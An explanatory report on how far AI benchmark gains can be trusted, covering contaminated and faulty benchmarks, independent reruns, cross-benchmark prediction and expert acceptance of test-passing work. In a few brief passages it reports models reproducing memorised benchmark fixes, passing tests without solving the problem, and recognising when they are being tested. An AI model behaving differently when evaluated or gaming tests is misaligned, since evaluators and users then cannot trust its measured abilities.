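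A low score from an outside tester can also come from the tester's setup. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting services on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found differences between the services for every model. Some services returned errors or cut answers short. One never received the effort setting, so a model scored the same at all three levels. The services handled GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A low independent score in the first days after launch is therefore weak evidence against the announced gain, at least for open models that many companies host.

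### Leaked answers

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers appeared in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects that OpenAI had experts select in 2024. Developers reported scores on it at almost every launch until February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting them.

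OpenAI gave two reasons. First, many of the tests were faulty. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and it found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

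Second, the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini reproduced the new code and the line numbers of the change.

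The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that has to work out the solution will almost certainly fail, but one that remembers the original fix can pass. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Four months later, Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing only about 25 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed some correctly, but memory is the likelier explanation for many of them. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, and the whole gain between the two models, about 32 problems, could have come from the faulty ones.

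An independent rerun doesn't expose contamination, because leaked answers help the model just as much when an outsider runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still reports scores for the benchmark but labels it flawed.

Private tasks reduce the risk but make scores harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI measured a 6.2-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its internal test of consulting, finance and design projects, which nobody outside the company can rerun. Snorkel AI describes a compromise for Agents' Last Exam, whose official leaderboard uses private tasks that become public when new ones replace them, about every six months.

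### Faulty tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because no model could reproduce a complete fix from it from memory, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the software projects then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

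Most of the faults make correct work fail. Some tests require details that the instructions leave out, and some instructions mislead the model. A smaller group of faults lets incomplete work pass because the tests check too little. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that group, and the agents put 4.1% there.

The interval of 6.4 to 15.2 points for Fable 5's gain does not account for broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the 10.8-point gain is an average of the gain on sound tasks, weighted 0.7, and the gain on broken ones, weighted 0.3. Nobody has published the two separately. If the models did equally well on the broken tasks, Fable's gain on the sound ones would be 15.4 points. If Fable gained 20 points on the broken tasks, perhaps by better guessing what the hidden tests required, its gain on the sound ones would be 6.9 points. Fable is ahead in both cases, but the size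 of its lead is much less certain than the interval implies.

Epoch's audit of FrontierMath found even more errors. They affected 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In an update on 12 June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied infers that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

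Wrong answer keys tend to hide gains. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, two models that could solve 40% and 60% of the problems would score 30% and 45%, so a gain of 20 points would look like 15. The models would still rank in the same order, because the wrong keys would lower both scores. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are different because a contaminated model can pass them when an uncontaminated one fails.

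Scores from before and after a benchmark is corrected aren't directly comparable. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with 98% on that tier, comparing it with an older model's score on the uncorrected problems would have been unfair, because part of the difference would have come from Epoch's corrections. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which is a reason to prefer results on the problems OpenAI hasn't seen.

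### Developers' scores against independent runs

Despite these cases, the best direct comparison suggests that developers do not routinely exaggerate. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond with the score from Epoch's own runs. It then tested whether each gap was larger than the standard error of Epoch's result would explain.

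| Model | Published (%) | Epoch's runs (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
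| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Even Llama 4 Maverick, whose LMArena rating had been misleading, scored within three points of its published result on a test with fixed answers.

A larger study, "Close, But How Close?", reached a similar result. It paired developers' scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Its methods page, *How We Built This*, gives 0.2 points as typical of the average over-reporting. The study runs to March 2026 and has enough data on only 15 benchmarks.

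Both comparisons have limits. Epoch's test could miss an exaggeration of three or four points by a single developer, because the standard errors are two to three points. Six of the eight gaps favour the developer, although the average gap is only 0.7 points. GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to run consistently, since its questions are fixed, with four options each, and it needs no tools. When Epoch varied the prompt and other settings for one open model, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than chance would explain.

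The larger study discards pairs in which the developer and the independent tester used different models or versions of a benchmark, and it sets aside unusually large gaps as possible data errors. Those rules make sense for checking whether developers report their results honestly, but they also remove cases like o3, in which the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. The study also cannot detect training on test questions.

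Announced and independently measured scores occasionally differ on simple tests. Anthropic announced 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts.

Even if the new model's score is accurate, the announced gain may not be, because it also depends on the other model's score. Digital Applied notes that in the June launch, Anthropic copied its rivals' scores from the rivals' own documents without rerunning the tests. A bias of one or two points hardly affects a ten-point gain but can account for all of a two-point gain.

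### Gains that hold and gains that shrink

A gain is most likely to hold if the developer measured it on the model it released, over several hundred tasks with fixed answers, and it also appears on tests the developer did not choose. For example, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 in coding by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 20.2 on Mercor's APEX-SWE. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported smaller gains on that test, which comes from Snorkel AI: 6.7 points for code that works and 4.1 once a judge also marked the design. All of these results favour Fable 5, so a forecaster could have been confident about the direction of the gain. Its size varied about fivefold, and none of the tests measured the model's effect on developers' output or whether project maintainers would accept its code.

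A claim that covers several fields may hold in only some of them, so a forecast needs separate evidence for each field. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in several fields, including software engineering, where it trailed Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the model's record on that index was in mathematics.

Gains tend to shrink when the developer used a prerelease model, far more computation than customers can buy, or a harness that few customers will use. They also tend to shrink when the developer picked the test for its impressive result. If a developer compared two equally good models on 20 unrelated tests, about one difference would fall outside the 95% margin by luck alone. Even when the new model really is better, it was probably also lucky on the test with the largest gain, so its lead on fresh tasks is likely to be smaller.

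Leads of a few points on a small benchmark are the least reliable. Opus 5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on an archived version of Sun and colleagues' Agents' Last Exam, which had 147 public tasks. On v1.1, Astra leads by 1.5 points. Both leads are well within the margin that chance allows, so chance is enough to explain the reversal.

Another problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

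The same calculations of chance variation apply in any field, and mismatched test conditions have turned up in mathematics and puzzle games as well as in coding. Evidence about faulty and leaked tasks comes mainly from coding and mathematics, where an auditor can run the code or rework the problem. For tests of legal, financial or office work, a forecaster should assume that faults exist and that nobody has counted them yet. Those tests also tend to have fewer tasks, so an announced gain must be larger to be convincing.

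## Predicting results on work-like tests from other test scores

A gain that passes these checks may still not appear on work-like tests. These tests often have no score for a new model on launch day, since people may need weeks to grade its answers. A forecaster can estimate the missing score from the model's scores on other tests, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

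### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and proposed a single underlying ability to explain it. Psychologists call this a general factor, one number per person that, with a suitable weight for each test, accounts for much of the variance in people's scores (their spread around the average). AI models show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people, and finds that one factor explains 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

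Models that rank high on benchmarks in one subject also tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. By these medians, a coding score predicts a mathematics score nearly as well as another mathematics score does.

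Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, apparently unrelated tasks depend on one ability, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but a gain in coding should carry over to, say, tax accounting in the deep world even if the developer never thought about tax, whereas in the contingent world it would carry over only if the developer also worked on something like tax.

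The essay found some evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor was removed, a weaker second pattern remained, in which some models were good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed it most were all Anthropic's. Krakauer points to more mundane causes of the general factor: developers train on overlapping text and aim at the same known benchmarks, and later models are better at everything. Krakauer also found that the factor's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released since September 2024. The second figure is based on four models, so the fall is only a hint that predicting from other tests may be getting harder.

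### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor to place models on one scale even when they have not taken the same tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

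1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

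The score gains in a launch table depend on each benchmark's slope as well as on how much the model improved. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%. Above a capability of about 170, the expected score on ARC-AGI exceeds 99%, so further improvement barely changes it.

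A forecaster can use the formula to predict a new model's score on a work-like test from its value on Epoch's index. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are inputs to that index, so this is a real prediction only if Epoch calculated the value before those scores came in. The index also uses each model's best score across effort settings, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting should expect worse performance.

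The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say this is plainly untrue but assume it for simplicity. They checked the index against time horizons, METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in log time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than predicting the average time horizon for every model. Combining many tests usually predicts better than picking the one that seems most relevant.

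When models score differently than predicted, the differences follow their developers' priorities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

In a more recent example, Claude Fable 5.2's score more than doubled on the Remote Labor Index but barely rose on the Legal Agent Benchmark. In Epoch's formula, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), should rise by the test's slope, *α*, times the gain in capability. It rose by 1.17 on the first test and 0.13 on the second. For a single gain in capability to produce both increases, the first test's slope would have to be about nine times the second's, whereas ARC-AGI's slope is less than three times WeirdML's. More likely, the model improved much more at freelance projects than at legal work, so the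 index alone would be a poor guide for a law firm.

### Predicting economic benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured predictive validity, or how well a model's other scores predict its score on an economic benchmark, Zhu's term for one that stands in for paid work or multi-step tool use. The data came from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to use, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had run every test in one harness, which removes many of the mismatches that make launch tables hard to compare.

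Four of the twelve tests were economic: GDPval, in which a judge compares professional documents and other finished work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, a command-line test; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which the model serves a simulated customer. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu rescaled every benchmark to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For each economic benchmark, a program divided the 96 configurations into five groups. It used four groups to estimate how the economic score related to the other eleven scores, then predicted the economic score for the fifth group. It repeated this until every configuration had a prediction. The results below are averages over the four economic benchmarks.

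| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Plain average of the other eleven scores | 77% | 0.47 |
| Leading factor alone | 11% | 0.95 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 80% | 0.44 |

A forecaster can predict nearly as well from a plain average of the other test scores as from anything more elaborate. Using the three factors instead reduced the error slightly, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but this held only with the linear methods that fitted best. With two methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better. The leading factor alone predicted badly, and Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine its direction.

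The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it explained more variance than a factor found in random numbers would, and only the general factor passed. The three-factor version also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so its advantage was not specific to work. A model that leads on eleven tests will probably lead on the twelfth, whatever the twelfth is supposed to measure, so a lead on an economic benchmark is less additional evidence than it appears.

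Individual predictions can still be far off. The three factors explained 88% of the variance on GDPval, but Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the configurations that scored well below theirs.

A forecaster on launch day also has less data than Zhu had. When predicting GDPval, the program could use scores from the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not test it without them. For most configurations, its training data also included models released later.

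Much cheaper tests can also predict scores on agentic benchmarks, in which a model has to use tools over many steps. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores on four agentic benchmarks from 100 questions chosen from 19 simple benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, its predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly, for less than 1% of the cost of the full tests. To predict SWE-bench Verified, which consists of text-only programming problems, the method relied heavily on visual puzzles and retrieval questions, because those separated the strongest models best. The prediction seems to work more through the general factor than through any skill the tests obviously share.

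### Turning a prediction into a probability

Suppose the average of other tests predicts that a new model will score 0.5 standard deviations higher than an older one on a work-like test. If scores on that test have a standard deviation of 12 points across models, the predicted lead is 6 points. Each model's actual score will differ from its prediction by an error, which in Zhu's data was typically 0.474 standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in the lead is

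√(0.474² + 0.474²) = 0.670

The new model scores higher if the error doesn't wipe out the predicted lead. If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the probability is Φ(0.5 / 0.670) = Φ(0.746) ≈ 0.77, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Other leads give other probabilities:

| Predicted lead, in standard deviations | Probability of scoring higher (plain average) | Probability of scoring higher (three factors) |
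|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 95% |

The calculation depends on both assumptions. Errors are probably not independent when the two models come from the same developer. If Claude models tend to beat their predictions on coding, the new model and its predecessor will both beat theirs, and much of the error cancels in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability for a predicted lead of 0.5 rises to about 85%. Rival models with opposite specialities could have negatively correlated errors, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower the probability to 74%.

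The errors also aren't quite normally distributed. The prediction for Grok on GDPval missed by more than three times the typical error for that benchmark. With normal errors, that should happen about once in a thousand predictions, and Zhu had only 96. Large misses are evidently more common than a normal distribution implies, so the 93% and 95% in the last row are too high.

The predicted lead also has to be unbiased. Zhu's came from one tester's runs, whereas developers choose which tests to include in their own tables. If that choice accounted for a third of the apparent lead, the true predicted lead would be 0.33 and the probability 69%.

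### Models released weeks apart

The 77% of variance explained (its match with the 0.77 above is a coincidence) makes forecasting look easier than it is for the comparison most buyers face, because Zhu's configurations include weak older models and strong recent ones, which almost any test can tell apart. Release date alone explained about half the variance in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain with so few models.

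If a typical error is 0.474, its variance is about 0.225. The scores of all the models have a variance of 1, so the other tests leave about 22% of it unexplained. Suppose the scores of models released within a few weeks of each other spread half as widely, so that their variance is 0.25. If the errors stay the same size, the unexplained share is 0.225/0.25, or 90%, and the other tests explain only 10% of the differences among these models. Half is an illustrative figure, because nobody has published the actual spread for models that close in age, and the errors might also shrink somewhat.

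Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, which nearly any benchmark would rank in a similar order, but benchmarks may well rank models released within a year of each other differently. The results from Song and colleagues suggest the same problem. Of their four targets, SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error, 2.1 points, but also the worst ordering, with 79% of pairs in the right order. Its scores were probably so close together that even small errors reversed the order of some pairs.

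For two rival models released in the same month, the predicted lead is therefore likely to fall in the upper rows of the table. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch's formula converts to a lead of only about two percentage points on WeirdML. For such a pair, a starting estimate of 55% or 60% is more sensible than 77%, unless the new model leads by a wide margin on several independent tests.

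None of these probabilities yet applies to work outside tests. Zhu's twelve benchmarks all come from one leaderboard, and on GDPval the judge compares two pieces of work without having to use either. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

### Where prediction is weaker

An average of eleven tests can predict well even if some of them predict poorly on their own. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models four popular tests of common sense, such as choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and eight tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. The tests predicted results fairly well on two of the eight tasks, one about characters who hold false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For most of the others, the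 prediction was weak or depended on the scoring method, and on one task, about what a speaker implies, better scores on the common-sense tests sometimes correlated with worse results.

These tests would have been a poor guide for choosing a model. The top three models on a common-sense test and the top three on a task typically had only about one model in common. Once Gevers and Daelemans allowed for model size, developer and general test scores, no relationship remained statistically significant. They also found that cleaned-up versions of the four tests predicted no better than the originals, since removing faulty questions makes scores more accurate without making the test more relevant.

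The study doesn't contradict Zhu's. Its largest model has 72 billion parameters, none is a current frontier model, and some tasks have few questions. One has 31, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 9 points, which can hide a real relationship. With only 23 models, the study also had little power to detect a relationship beyond general ability. It is better evidence against relying on one test because its name sounds relevant than against averaging many tests.

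In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) question tests that claim to measure intelligence, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles. Models that did better on the puzzles were not reliably better in LMArena's votes or on practical tasks like extracting names from text and answering programming questions. Their evidence is two charts, and LMArena is an imperfect standard, as Meta's Llama 4 showed. Their proposal is more useful. They would judge a model by its average performance over the range of tasks one cares about, rather than look for an underlying intelligence.

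A forecaster can estimate a new model's gain on a work-like test by weighting its gains on other tests by each task's share of the work. Suppose the model gains 10 points on coding tests and 2 on document tests. An office whose work is 90% documents and 10% coding should expect a gain of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points on a test that matches its work. A buyer who looked only at the coding score would expect 10 points, more than three times as much.

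Tests matched to an occupation may help where general ones are too coarse. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play workers in different occupations and write requests they might make of a chatbot. A second model graded the answers. For 43 occupations in GDPval, they compared how these tests and GDPval ranked ten models. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, and their tests matched or beat general benchmarks in most comparisons. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, against more than $500,000 for GDPval's. The study covers only ten models, all well behind today's best, but little other evidence on prediction reaches well beyond coding.

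### Tests that no model has taken

All these methods need scores from earlier models on the work-like test. When a test is new, the forecaster may have only a description of it. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with a description of each test with its name and results removed. They asked other models to guess the score from the description. On results published in 2025, GPT-5's guesses were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the overall average. It did no better on earlier results, which it might have seen in training, so memory probably doesn't explain its success. In a small trial, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same questions.

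An error of 15 points is far too large for predicting which of two frontier models will score higher. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of a test would be harder, especially when the real gap was large. Forecasters can use such a guess mainly to check whether a planned test is likely to be so easy or so hard that two good models would get nearly the same score.

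## Whether experts accept work that passes the tests

A forecaster may predict a model's test score correctly and still not know whether the person who asked for the work would accept it. The difference between passing tests and being accepted is easiest to measure cleanly in software, because a program can check a piece of code and the project's maintainers can judge the same code by hand.

### What maintainers made of code that passed

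METR made that comparison in a study published in March 2026. It collected 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, the older coding benchmark. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, decided whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project). The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one.

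Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so some rejections depend more on the reviewer than on the code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected ones were close, since about 85% of the human changes were rated at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

METR therefore reports acceptance as a share of this human baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its normalised score is 34 / 68 = 50%, so they accept its changes half as often as human changes that had already been merged. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the automated tests. The baseline comes from 47 changes, which gives it a 95% margin of about 13 points either way, so a raw 34% could normalise to anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals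 don't include this uncertainty.

The firm result is that maintainers' acceptance, after normalisation, averaged 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, and was about as large when METR counted as accepted any change at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. The approximate averages can be worked out from the two gaps. Normalisation divides the raw acceptance share *m* by 0.68, so *m*/0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2, and *m* is about 23%. Normalised acceptance is then about 33%, against about 58% for the automated tests.

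The evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than automated scores is much weaker. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 20 points. The same arithmetic as before gives a rise of about 28 points a year for the automated score and 18 for acceptance. On that estimate, acceptance rose about two-thirds as fast as the automated score, but the interval allows anything from about a quarter as fast to equally fast. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

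Individual releases improved in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without fixing the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work than of 3.7 Sonnet's, though far more of Opus 4's failures involved only style or project conventions. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 but wrote code of clearly lower quality. METR also estimated both models' time horizons at a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was slightly longer when judged by the automated tests (39 minutes versus 35) but shorter when judged by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes versus 4). These estimates are noisy, but they show how a small lead on tests over a rival developer's model can disappear or reverse when maintainers review the code.

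METR lists several limits, which bias the result in different directions. The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, and better prompting would probably fix many of the faults, so the gap looks larger than it would be in use. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, which favoured the models. They also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on new code, and may have recognised some of the human changes. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the automated tests. In a small check this was wrong for one problem in 27, but OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests more often than that, so some acceptable work may be missing from the count.

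The study's main limitation for a forecast made now is its age. Its newest model is Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and reviewers may well reject less of the test-passing code that current models write. The study also covers only one harness and 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

### How GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and FrontierCode grade work

Some newer benchmarks try to include expert acceptance in the grade. They do this in different ways, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the third step a score already covers.

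GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine economic sectors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, the model plays a police firearms trainer who has to write the chief a formal report on buying new duty rifles. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years in their field designed tasks that take a person four to seven hours, other experts and AI models did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which were AI-generated. This is a fair comparison with professional work, but the graders don't have to use the documents. A police chief who buys rifles based on the report may find faults that a grader misses.

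The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, one of the index's makers. The AI model gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole job. Because a project counts only if human evaluators find the delivery at least as good as the professional's, a model that does 90% of every job well can score zero. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that evaluators look at the files in a web viewer. A real client might open a 3D model and try to change it.

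FrontierCode grades code by a maintainer's standards, and its blocking checks and penalties for unrequested changes target problems similar to those METR's maintainers cited when they rejected working code. Its scores should therefore need less discounting than SWE-bench Verified scores, though only a blind review by maintainers would show how much less. If each of FrontierCode's 132 tasks were simply pass or fail, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 12 points. Fable 5.2's 16.7-point gain over Fable 5.1 is therefore probably real, but its 3.6-point lead over Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

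AI judges are cheaper than people but tend to overrate new models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens the AI's delivery and a human's in the right applications, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. Its developers tuned it on older models until its pass rate matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. On two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

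Such a judge could miss the problem with one of GPT-5.5's deliveries. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive one with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge would have to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

### The Remote Labor Index through 2026

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects. The table shows some later results, the first four from the Center for AI Safety's page and the other four from Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

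| Model | Automation rate (%) | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

Two scores have been published for Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%, or 35 passes among the 218 projects graded by then. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240. The graders probably finished the other 22 projects later and passed three of them. That is about 14%, close to the rate on the first 218, which fits a report by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *AI打工大排行* (2026), that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

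The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points and could easily be chance. The step to Fable 5.2 is 23.4 points with a margin of about 8, so chance can't explain it.

Better test conditions explain part of the rise earlier in the year. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding harness, gave it a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Opus 4.6 was tested in a different harness, so its 4.2% isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Before crediting all of Fable 5.2's gain to the model, a forecaster would want to know that its harness and budget matched Fable 5.1's. A customer who gives either model ten minutes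 and no critic should expect a lower acceptance rate.

The size of a gain in acceptance also depends on the starting point. Suppose the quality of a model's deliveries follows a bell curve and the client accepts everything above a fixed line. If the average delivery is two standard deviations below the line, the client accepts 2.3%. Three successive improvements of half a standard deviation raise acceptance to 6.7%, 15.9% and 30.9%, which are gains of about 4, 9 and 15 points. A small rise from a low base can therefore reflect as much improvement as a large rise from a higher one. On this scale, the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is 0.38 standard deviations and the step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is 0.70, so Fable 5.2's gain is unusually large even after allowing for its higher starting point.

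The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on these projects did not fall as the time a professional needed went up, so a forecaster can't assume that models will manage short jobs before long ones. The models could not transcribe music, which is quick for someone skilled, but could finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that take people hours.

### Work that meets most of the requirements

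Epoch AI staff tested models on their own tasks and scored the work against the checklist they would use for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

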